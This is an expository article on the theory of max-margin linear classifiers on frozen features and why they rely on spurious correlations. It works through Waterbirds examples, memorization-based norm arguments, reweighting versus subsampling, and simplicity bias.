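# Why max-margin linear classifiers on frozen features rely on spurious correlations

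## Linear heads, frozen features and the max-margin solution

A common way to build a classifier is to take a neural network pretrained on a large general dataset, keep its weights fixed, and fit a small model on its outputs. The network, or encoder, turns each photograph or sentence into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Because the encoder's weights stay fixed, the same input always produces the same vector, and these vectors are called frozen features. The small model is usually linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Researchers call this model a linear head or a linear probe.

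Linear heads trained on frozen features often rely on spurious correlations. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs represents the background as well as the animal. If most of the seabirds in the head's training photographs appear over water, the head can score well by detecting water, and it will then fail on a gull in a forest. This happens even when the features also contain a reliable signal about the bird. Most theoretical work on the problem studies the max-margin classifier, because two theorems connect it to the way people normally fit heads.

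### The loss

A linear head with weights $w$ gives a feature vector $x$ the score $w \cdot x$. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the margin is $m = y\,(w \cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a head, minimizes the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, over the training examples. The loss is 0.69 at margin 0, 0.007 at margin 5 and about 5 at margin $-5$. It never reaches zero, however large the margin.

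Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the weights that minimize the average loss over all training examples. Practitioners often add an L2 penalty, a constant times $\|w\|^2$, to keep the weights small. Neither the loss nor the penalty depends on why a feature predicts the label, so a feature that determines the label and one that only correlates with it in the training data both lower the average loss.

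### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature determines the label wherever the model is used, while a spurious feature correlates with the label only in the training data. To study the difference under controlled conditions, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset named Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used pixel-level masks to cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection, then pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

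Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The background matches the label in the majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and conflicts with it in the minority groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, a little over 1%. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that there are enough images of the minority groups to measure accuracy on them.

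A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts from the background alone is right on 95% of images mixed in the training proportions, but wrong on every image in both minority groups. Because average accuracy barely reflects this failure, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group.

Two other datasets are common in this literature. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people are men. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature because they appear mostly in contradictions. Dividing each of the three labels into pairs with and without negation gives six groups.

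The table gives test accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues measured after ordinary ERM training.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

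These results come from pretrained networks (ResNet-50 for images, BERT for text) with every layer fine-tuned on the biased data, not frozen, so the encoder could also have learned the spurious correlation. All three models fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples even in their worst group, and the problem appears only on new examples.

### The max-margin classifier

A dataset is linearly separable when some choice of weights gives every training example a positive margin. Frozen features are often numerous enough to nearly guarantee this. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that if the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, the data are separable whatever the labels, because one can solve for a $w$ whose score on each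 example equals its label exactly. Waterbirds with ResNet-50 does not meet this condition, since the network outputs 2,048 features and there are 4,795 images. The data may still be separable, but the number of features does not guarantee it.

Separable data have infinitely many separating directions. When $w$ has length 1, the smallest margin over the training set, $\gamma$, is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. The max-margin classifier is the direction that maximizes this distance.

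Most derivations use an equivalent form. Take a unit vector $u$ with smallest margin $\gamma$ and stretch it to $w = u/\gamma$. The smallest margin is now exactly 1, and the length of $w$ is $1/\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ thus corresponds to a short $w$, and the max-margin classifier is the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

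The examples with a margin of exactly 1 are the support vectors, and deleting any other example would leave the solution unchanged. The head relies on whichever features let it give every example a margin of at least 1 with the shortest weight vector.

### Two ways logistic regression gets there

Nobody who runs logistic regression asks for the max-margin classifier. The logistic loss leads to it anyway on separable data, by two routes.

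Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved the first in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (2003). As the L2 penalty on a linear head shrinks toward zero, the direction of the fitted weights converges to the max-margin direction. The weights grow without limit as the penalty shrinks, because the loss approaches zero only as the margins keep growing. Once the weights are large enough, the direction with the larger smallest margin has the lower loss. For example, suppose two unit directions have smallest margins of 0.10 and 0.09, and both are scaled up by a factor $t$. On a dataset the size of Waterbirds, the first has a total loss of at most $4795\,e^{-0.10t}$, while the second has a loss of at least about $e^{-0.09t}$ from its worst example alone. The first therefore has the lower loss once $t$ exceeds $\ln(4795)/0.01$, or about 848, however large the second direction's margins are on the other examples.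 The theorem also covers the exponential loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines, but it fails for losses that decay more slowly, such as $1/m$.

The second route needs no penalty at all. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that plain gradient descent on the logistic loss produces weights of the form

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

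where $t$ counts the steps, $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The starting point does not matter, and neither does the step size so long as it is small enough. The reason lies in the gradient. Each example contributes to it in proportion to roughly $e^{-m}$, so as the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate every update. The weights end up as a positive combination of those few examples, and that is exactly the condition that characterizes the max-margin solution. The theorem fits a head on frozen features particularly well, because with the encoder fixed the problem really is linear. A version for several classes holds too.

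The head's direction converges to the max-margin direction very slowly, however. The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance between the two directions falls only like $1/\log t$. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million, and then from a million to a trillion to halve it again. As a result, a head that acquires a spurious weight early can keep it through any realistic training run.

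Rough alignment with the max-margin direction arrives much sooner. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, ran gradient descent on two toy datasets and found that the weights came close to this direction early on, while their length was still growing slowly. The paper's theorem guarantees less alignment than its simulations show. For inputs of length at most 1 and a dataset with margin $\gamma$, it guarantees a cosine of up to about $\sqrt{\gamma}$. With a margin of 0.04, that is a cosine of around 0.2, which is better than the 0.04 from the classical perceptron argument but still far from 1.

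Two technical conditions matter in practice. The bias toward the L2 max-margin solution is specific to gradient descent and its close relatives. When Soudry and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, on a small dataset with one coordinate stretched twentyfold, it was still at a different separator after two million passes through the data. The theorem also assumes a score with no constant term. Adding an intercept in the usual way, as an extra feature that always equals 1, means the minimum-norm problem penalizes the intercept along with the other weights.

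### Data that overlap, penalties that stay

Real heads often violate the assumption that the training data are separable. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) analyzes gradient descent in this case. If the classes overlap completely, so that any direction that classifies one example correctly misclassifies another, the loss has a single finite minimum and the weights converge to it. Every example then affects where the minimum lies. In mixed data, where part of the training set can be separated without changing the predictions on the rest, the weights still grow without bound, along a ray whose direction is the max-margin separator of the separable part.

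A penalty that stays well above zero also generally gives a solution other than max-margin, though the difference may matter less than it sounds. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that an L2 penalty of any strength discourages reliance on directions in which the features vary little, just as the minimum-norm objective does. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that the path of gradient descent stays within an angle of 45 degrees of the path of L2-penalized solutions, with lengths that differ by a factor of at most 3.415. Forty-five degrees is a loose bound, and how close actual heads come to the max-margin direction on real encoders has to be measured.

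The problem also occurs outside the theorems' ideal case. In the fine-tuning experiments on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues also trained ERM models with a penalty ten thousand times the usual one, which kept them from fitting all the training data. Worst-group test accuracy was 21.3%, compared with 60.0% for the model that had fitted everything. Stopping after a single epoch, one pass through the data, gave 6.7%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. When a model trained only to minimize average loss cannot fit every example, it loses accuracy on the smallest groups first.

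### Two features by hand

The smallest case that shows the mechanism has two features, both of which agree with the label on every training example. Let the core feature have size $a$ and the spurious feature size $b$, so that an example with label $y$ has the feature vector $x = (ay,\, by)$. Multiplying by the label gives $(a, b)$ for every example, and all the constraints of the minimum-norm problem collapse into one:

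$$a\,w_1 + b\,w_2 \ge 1.$$

The shortest vector that satisfies this points along $(a, b)$ itself, because any component at right angles to $(a, b)$ adds length without adding margin. Scaling it to meet the constraint gives

$$w = \frac{(a,\, b)}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

Now take a test example whose features disagree: the core feature still matches the label but the spurious one has flipped, so that $x = (ay,\, -by)$. Its margin is

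$$y\,(w \cdot x) = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

The larger feature determines the prediction. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the weights are $(0.1,\, 0.3)$ and the margin is $-0.8$, so the head misclassifies the example by a margin nearly as large as the margin of 1 it had on every training example. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the margin is $+0.8$, and if the features are equally large, the score is zero.

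The head $(1, 0)$, which uses only the core feature, also separates this training set and would classify every disagreeing example correctly. But its length is 1, against 0.32 for the max-margin head, and the minimum-norm problem selects the shortest head that meets the margin constraints. The encoder determines $a$ and $b$, and it may represent a background with larger numbers than a beak for reasons unrelated to which is more reliable. In this example, logistic regression returns the max-margin direction however one tunes it. Every gradient step from a start at zero points along $(a, b)$, so stopping early doesn't change the direction, and the same direction is optimal under any L2 penalty.

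A single minority example, whose two features disagree, adds a second constraint, $a\,w_1 - b\,w_2 \ge 1$. Adding the two constraints gives $w_1 \ge 1/a$, so the shortest solution is $(1/a,\, 0)$. The spurious weight drops to exactly zero, however large $b$ is. Waterbirds contains about 240 minority examples, so a max-margin head on two clean features would ignore the background.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) extracted Waterbirds features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18. They passed the features through random projections to make heads of different sizes, and trained each head with a loss that gave all four groups equal total weight. The lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, came from a head with only 90 random features, too few to fit all the training images. Heads large enough to fit every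 training image had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%. The frozen features therefore did contain a pattern that carries over to the minority groups, and the small head used it. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, a larger head could have reached zero training error by using the same pattern and memorizing the remaining images. The large heads seem instead to have relied on the background and memorized the birds on the wrong background.

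## Memorizing the minority examples (2020)

The large Waterbirds heads in the last experiment fitted every training image, including the birds on the wrong background, but still did badly on new birds of that kind. Sagawa and colleagues explain this failure by counting the examples that a head has to memorize. A head that predicts from the background has to memorize the few birds on the wrong background, while one that predicts from the bird has to memorize every image in which the bird is hard to recognize, and such images occur in all four groups. Memorizing an example lengthens the weight vector. If the minority is small enough, relying on the background gives the shorter vector, so the max-margin classifier relies on it.

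### Experiments with model size

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned networks with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), whose loss always targets whichever group is currently doing worst. On CelebA, when the network could fit all the training data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ERM. With an L2 penalty a thousand times the usual one, which kept the network from fitting everything, group DRO reached 86.7%. The capacity to fit every example seemed to hurt the minority, so the 2020 study varied that capacity directly by changing the size of the model.

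All the main experiments used a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that every group has the same total weight. In Waterbirds, the largest group (landbirds on land) has 3,498 images and the smallest (waterbirds on land) has 56, so each image in the smallest group counts about 62 times as much as one in the largest.

For CelebA, the study trained ResNet10, a small convolutional network, at widths from 1 to 96, which set the number of channels in each layer. These networks learned all their layers from CelebA, so the features were not frozen. The worst-group test error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and above 60% for networks wide enough to fit the whole training set.

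The Waterbirds experiment, by contrast, does test frozen features, since only the logistic regression on top was trained on Waterbirds. The heads had between 1 and 10,000 random features, each a random combination of the ResNet-18's 512 outputs, with negative values set to zero. Without that nonlinear step, the features would span at most 512 dimensions, and a head with more than 512 features could fit no more than a head with 512. The encoder was not trained on the biased data, so bias learned during fine-tuning cannot explain why the 90-feature head beat all the heads that fitted the training data.

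Average test error instead improved with model size, so choosing models by average accuracy would have favored the large ones. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) points out that the finding that size hurts concerns the reweighted loss. Under plain ERM, even a small model tends to do poorly on the minority, and later experiments on larger pretrained networks did not always find that size hurts.

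To test which properties of the data matter, Sagawa and colleagues ran simulations with artificial inputs. Half of the coordinates were core features, centered on the label, and the other half were spurious features, centered on an attribute that usually agreed with the label. They fitted reweighted logistic regression on growing numbers of random features, varying the majority's share of the data and how much noisier the core coordinates were than the spurious ones. Larger models hurt the minority when the majority's share was large and the spurious coordinates were much less noisy than the core ones, but they helped every group when the groups were equal in size.

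### A model with room to memorize

The theory strips the problem down to one core number, one spurious number and a long vector of noise. Let $y$ be the label and $a$ the spurious attribute, both $+1$ or $-1$. Majority examples have $a = y$ and minority examples have $a = -y$. Each input is $x = (x_{\text{core}}, x_{\text{spu}}, x_{\text{noise}})$, with

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

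The noise has $N$ coordinates and contains no information about the label. Its squared length is close to $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ whatever $N$ is. When $N$ is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly at right angles.

This makes memorization easy to describe. Adding a multiple of one training example's noise vector to the weights changes the score of that example and leaves the other scores almost alone. It also does nothing for a new example, whose noise vector is at right angles to all the old ones. To raise one example's margin by $d$, the head needs a multiple of $d/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, and this adds

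$$\frac{d^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

to the squared norm of the weights. Every example that the core and spurious features leave short of a margin of 1 has to make up the shortfall this way.

Theorem 1 of the study compares a head with many noise coordinates to a head with none. Write $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ for the numbers of majority and minority examples, and $n$ for their sum. The theorem assumes that

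- the majority makes up at least $1 - 1/2001$ of the data, or 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, and there are at least 100 minority examples;
- the core feature is noisy, with $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$;
- the spurious feature is nearly noiseless, with $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le 1/(16 \log 100\, n_{\text{maj}})$, which for 200,000 majority examples means a standard deviation of about 0.06;
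- the noise vectors are short, with $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$.

Then, for all sufficiently large $N$, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. With no noise coordinates, an imbalance of exactly 2,000 to 1, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$ and a noiseless spurious feature, the minimizer of the reweighted loss has a worst-group error below 1/4. The two classifiers differ only in the noise coordinates, which carry no information about the label. The second error is low because the spurious attribute agrees with the label exactly half the time after reweighting, so its best weight is zero. The core feature alone misclassifies the 16% of examples in each group whose core value falls on the wrong side of zero.

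### Counting what each head memorizes

Two propositions lead to the theorem. Proposition 1 concerns heads that give the core feature no weight. It shows that some separator of this kind has a squared norm of at most

$$C_1 + C_2\,\frac{n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

for constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. A simple construction shows where this comes from. The spurious feature has so little noise that, with high probability, every training value lies within 1/2 of $+1$ or $-1$. Give it a weight of 2. Every majority example then has a margin of at least 1 and needs nothing more. Every minority example has a margin no lower than $-3$, and memorizing it with a boost of 4 brings it up to 1. The squared norm comes to about $4 + 16\,n_{\text{min}}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. It grows with the number of minority examples and does not depend on how many majority examples there are.

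Proposition 2 concerns heads that give the spurious feature no weight. Every separator of this kind has a squared norm of at least

$$C_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

Because the core feature is noisy, at least 16% of the examples have a core value with the wrong sign. If the core weight is positive, the core feature doesn't help classify these examples, so each one's own noise must contribute at least 1 to its margin. A negative weight would be worse, since more than half of the examples would then be on the wrong side. The squared norm is therefore at least about $0.16\,n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. It grows with the size of the whole training set because wrong-sign examples are as common in the majority as in the minority.

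The theorem's conditions hold, for example, with 200,000 majority examples, 100 minority examples and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 0.5$. In this case, the head that uses only the spurious feature needs a squared norm of at most about 3,200, compared with more than 63,000 for the head that uses only the core feature.

The max-margin classifier can use both features, so comparing these two heads does not finish the proof. The rest of the argument is roughly that the max-margin classifier's squared norm is at most 3,200, since a separator with that squared norm exists. Each example that the two features alone would misclassify adds at least $1/0.5 = 2$ to the squared norm, so there can be at most 1,600 of them, or 0.8% of the majority. Let $c$ be the weight on the core feature and $s$ the weight on the spurious one. The two features misclassify a majority example when its core value, multiplied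 by its label, is below $-s/c$. With $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, this happens to at most 0.8% of majority examples only if $s/c$ is at least 1.41. A new minority example, whose spurious feature points the wrong way, is classified correctly only if its core value, multiplied by its label, exceeds $s/c$. At $s/c = 1.41$, about 66% of new minority examples fall short, close to the theorem's two thirds.

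### A worked case

An example with smaller numbers shows how the balance shifts with the group sizes. The spurious feature is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, the core feature has variance 1, and the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal with squared norm 100. The example starts with 900 majority and 100 minority examples.

If the head uses only the spurious feature, with a weight $s$ between 0 and 1, each majority example falls short of a margin of 1 by $1 - s$ and each minority example by $1 + s$. The squared norm is

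$$s^2 + \frac{900\,(1-s)^2}{100} + \frac{100\,(1+s)^2}{100},$$

which is smallest at $s = 16/22 \approx 0.73$, where it equals about 4.2. Most of that, about 3.0, pays for memorizing the 100 minority examples.

If the head uses only the core feature, with weight $c$, an example whose core value times its label is $z$ falls short by $1 - cz$ whenever that is positive. The squared norm is

$$c^2 + \frac{1000}{100}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\max(0,\, 1 - cz)^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(1, 1),$$

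and its minimum, near $c = 0.58$, is about 5.0. The spurious feature gives the shorter vector.

The table repeats the calculation for other group sizes. It also shows the actual max-margin head, which may use both features, and that head's error on new minority examples.

| Majority + minority examples | Norm², spurious feature only | Norm², core feature only | Norm², both features | Error on new minority examples |
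|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 + 100 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 63% |
| 500 + 500 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 16% |
| 100 + 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 16% |

With 900 majority and 100 minority training examples, the max-margin head has a weight of about 0.41 on the core feature and about 0.55 on the spurious feature. It misclassifies 63% of new minority examples and 1% of new majority examples. On test data mixed in the training proportions, its average error is about 7%, compared with 16% for a head that ignores the spurious feature. In the image experiments, average error also improved while the minority did worse.

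With 500 examples of each kind, the total number of examples and the norm of the core-only head are unchanged. The spurious feature now agrees with the label only half the time, and the max-margin head gives it no weight. The last row is for the original data with 800 majority examples discarded at random. Both norms fall, but the core-only norm falls much further, from 5.0 to 1.2, because most of the examples that the core-only head had to memorize were in the majority.

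### Which assumptions carry the theorem

The worked case lies well outside the theorem's conditions. Its imbalance is 9 to 1 instead of 2,000 to 1, and its noise vectors have a squared norm of 100, where the theorem would allow 0.0025. The mechanism therefore also occurs outside those conditions, though the theorem's guarantee applies only within them.

The proof depends mostly on the imbalance. In the rough argument above, the head can memorize at most a share of about $16\,n_{\text{min}}/n_{\text{maj}}$ of the majority examples. At 2,000 to 1 this is 0.8%, so the head must rely on the spurious feature. In Waterbirds the ratio is about 19 to 1 and the share is 84%, so the argument gives no useful bound. Waterbirds illustrates what the theory describes, but the theorem does not apply to it.

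The core feature also has to be noisy. If it had no noise, a core-only head would need a squared norm of 1 and no memorization, while a spurious-only head would still have to memorize the minority. Halving the standard deviation of the core feature in the 900 and 100 example reduces the core-only norm from 5.0 to 2.2, well below the spurious-only head's 4.2. But the max-margin head still gives the spurious feature some weight and misclassifies about 15% of new minority examples, compared with 2% for a head that uses only the core feature. Comparing the norms of the core-only and spurious-only heads therefore does not fully predict how the combined head behaves.

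The theorem limits the length of the noise vectors because easier memorization does not always increase the error on minority examples. When the noise vectors are very long, memorizing an example adds almost nothing to the norm of the head's weights, so the head memorizes majority and minority examples to nearly the same degree. Each feature's weight then reflects how well it agrees with the label on average, and $s/c$ approaches $(n_{\text{maj}} - n_{\text{min}})/n$. Because that ratio is below 1, the error on new minority examples stays below 50%. The theorem's two-thirds error requires memorization to add enough to the norm that the number of memorized examples matters.

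Finally, the noise vectors have to be nearly orthogonal, which requires many more noise coordinates than examples, and frozen features often don't have that many. The ResNet-18 in the Waterbirds experiment has 512 outputs for 4,795 images, and the head could memorize only after a random expansion to thousands of features. Heads can also rely on spurious features when they have fewer features than examples and can memorize little, a case the theory does not cover. On whether real networks memorize in the way the theory supposes, *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small portion of the neurons memorizes the minority examples in networks trained end to end with ERM.

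### Why reweighting does not change the limit

The large heads did badly even though the loss gave all four groups equal weight, because the minimum-norm problem requires a margin of at least 1 on each training example regardless of its weight in the loss. Giving an example a weight of 62 is like putting 62 copies of it in the training set, which repeats the same constraint 62 times and leaves the solution unchanged.

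Gradient descent on the reweighted loss reaches this solution too. For large margins, the weighted loss of an example is about

$$q\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln q)},$$

so a weight of $q$ has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by $\ln q$. For $q = 62$, that is 4.1. The shift matters a great deal when margins are around 5, and it is negligible when they are around 500. In terms of the formula $w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$ that Soudry and colleagues proved, the weights change only the bounded part, $\rho(t)$.

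They can still matter for a long time, because the other part grows so slowly. After a million steps $\log t$ is only about 14, and a shift of 4.1 is still 30% of that. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, bound the distance between the head's direction and the max-margin direction after $t$ steps by a quantity of the order of

$$\frac{\log n + D + M}{\gamma \log t}.$$

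Here $\gamma$ is the margin, $M$ limits how large the weights can be, and $D$ measures how far the weights are from the support vectors' proportions in the max-margin solution. Weights that favor the examples nearest the boundary speed up convergence, but every bounded set of weights leads to the same direction. The result holds only for separable data. Xu and colleagues show that when the classes overlap, the weights determine the solution on the overlapping part. This is consistent with reweighting working for the small Waterbirds heads and failing for the large ones.

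The theorem of Soudry and colleagues prompted Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, to test whether the weights also stop mattering in deep networks. They trained convolutional networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with class weights as extreme as 256 to 1 in either direction. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, their predictions no longer tracked the weights. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random starting point. The weights also lost their effect when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned all the layers of BERT, a pretrained language model, to detect paraphrases, but this took over 100 passes,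 and practitioners usually stop after three or four. An L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect, presumably because it kept the margins from growing large enough to make the weights irrelevant.

Changing the example weights during training does not avoid this problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves for a broad family of such methods that if the training error goes to zero and the classifier's direction converges, it converges to the max-margin direction. Changing the loss can help, however. If the loss falls like a power of the margin, $m^{-k}$, then weighting an example by $q$ has the same effect as dividing its margin by $q^{1/k}$. Because this change is proportional to the margin, its effect does not fade as the margins grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that with losses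 of this kind the limiting direction depends on the example weights. The argument against reweighting therefore depends on both separable data and the exponential tail of the logistic loss.

### Discarding majority examples

Subsampling keeps the smallest group whole and randomly discards examples from the other groups until all groups are the same size. In expectation, this gives each group the same influence on the average loss as reweighting does. But its effect on the max-margin classifier is quite different, because discarding an example removes its constraint.

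Removing an example changes the solution only if it was a support vector, and in the memorization model many majority examples are. In the worked case with 900 majority and 100 minority examples, about 55% of the majority falls short of a margin of 1 on the two features and so needs some memorization. Most of these examples have poor core values, and they are why a head that relies on the core feature needs such a long weight vector. Discarding 800 majority examples removes around 440 of these support vectors. The spurious weight then drops from 0.55 to zero, and the error on new minority examples from 63% to 16%.

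Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images, so the subsampled training set has 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the original. Wide networks trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 60% or more for those trained on all the data with a reweighted loss and 25.6% for the best narrow network. Again the networks learned all their layers from the data, so the gain could have come from better features as well as from a better final layer. The same procedure on Waterbirds leaves 224 images, 56 from each group.

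Average error is lowest with a large model and all the data. For the worst group, the study found that it was better to train either a large model on the subsampled data or a small model on all the data with a reweighted loss. Both options require knowing each training example's group, and subsampling also discards nearly all the information about the majority.

The memorization model is one of two explanations for why subsampling helps. The other, from *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), is based on extreme values. It applies to max-margin classifiers with as few as two features, one core and one spurious, and no separate noise coordinates for memorization. The max-margin boundary depends on the outermost points of each group, and larger Gaussian samples tend to have more extreme points. By the usual approximation $\sqrt{2 \log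 n}$, the largest of 900 standard Gaussian draws is typically near 3.7, and the largest of 100 is near 3.0. If the gap between the groups' extremes is more than about twice the size of the spurious feature, the max-margin classifier converges to the one trained without the minority. Subsampling makes the groups the same size, so their extremes are similar and worst-group error falls. For uniform distributions, whose extremes change little as the sample grows, the max-margin classifier converges to the core feature without subsampling. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the groups in Waterbirds features from a fine-tuned ResNet-50 had long tails along the direction of greatest variance, the case where their theory predicts that subsampling helps.

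## Simplicity bias and feature scale (2020 to 2025)

The memorization theory assumes that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core one. Other work from the same period starts from the fact that some features are easier to learn than others. Trained models often rely on the easier ones even when harder ones predict the label just as well, a tendency called simplicity bias. Researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple, and one influential definition does not apply to linear heads.

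### Counting linear pieces

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. On their simplest coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between $-1$ and $-0.1$, so one cut separates the classes. On a "slab" coordinate, the classes alternate along the line, so five slabs need four cuts and seven slabs need six.

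Shah et al. (2020) built datasets with 50 coordinates, one simple and 49 complex, each of which determines the label by itself. To see which ones a trained network used, they shuffled some coordinates' values across the test examples, which destroys their relation to the label. When they shuffled the simple coordinate, the network ranked examples no better than chance. When they shuffled all the complex coordinates at once, the network's scores hardly changed. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the data had no simple coordinate.

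A version with images stacks an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, and shuffling the photographs made no difference. But one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The networks also preferred the simple feature when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the simple coordinate allows at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-slab coordinate allows 100%. The networks used only the simple coordinate and reached about 95% test accuracy, even after a search over training settings. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they must have memorized many of the examples that the simple coordinate could not classify.

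All of these networks learned every layer from the data. A linear head on frozen features can make only one cut, so the definition doesn't rank the features for it. If the encoder represents the bird and the background each along a direction that one cut can separate, the two are equally simple. The head can't fully use a feature that needs four cuts unless the encoder has already turned it into a direction where one cut is enough.

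### Scale and learning speed

The data vary more along some directions in feature space than others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the variance along a direction $w$ is $w^\top \Sigma w / w^\top w$, and Holstege and colleagues call one classifier simpler than another if its direction has higher variance. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are uncorrelated directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. In the two-feature example, the max-margin head favored the larger feature because it needed only a small weight. Scale also determines how fast gradient descent learns a direction.

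The squared loss gives the clearest case. Take two uncorrelated features with mean zero and variances $\lambda_1 = 25$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. Gradient descent with very small steps on half the mean squared error changes each weight at the rate $\mathbb{E}[y x_j] - \lambda_j w_j$. The other feature's weight does not appear, because the features are uncorrelated. Starting from zero, the solution is

$$w_j(t) = w_j^*\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\lambda_j t}\bigr), \qquad w_j^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y x_j]}{\lambda_j}.$$

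At time 0.1, the first weight has covered $1 - e^{-2.5}$, or 92%, of the way to its final value, and the second has covered $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or 10%. The second weight takes until time 2.5 to reach 92%.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applies the same law to very wide neural networks, using the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Each entry of this matrix measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. For a linear head on frozen features, the entries are the dot products between the examples' feature vectors, so the law is exact.

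Under the squared loss, both features eventually reach their final weights, and neither affects the other's progress. With this loss, unlike the logistic loss, scale matters only if training stops early.

### Gradient starvation

Under the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by $1/(1 + e^m)$, where $m$ is its margin. This factor falls from 0.5 at margin 0 to 0.007 at margin 5. Once a strong feature has brought an example to margin 5, that example contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature. The 2018 paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* named this effect gradient starvation, for the case where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

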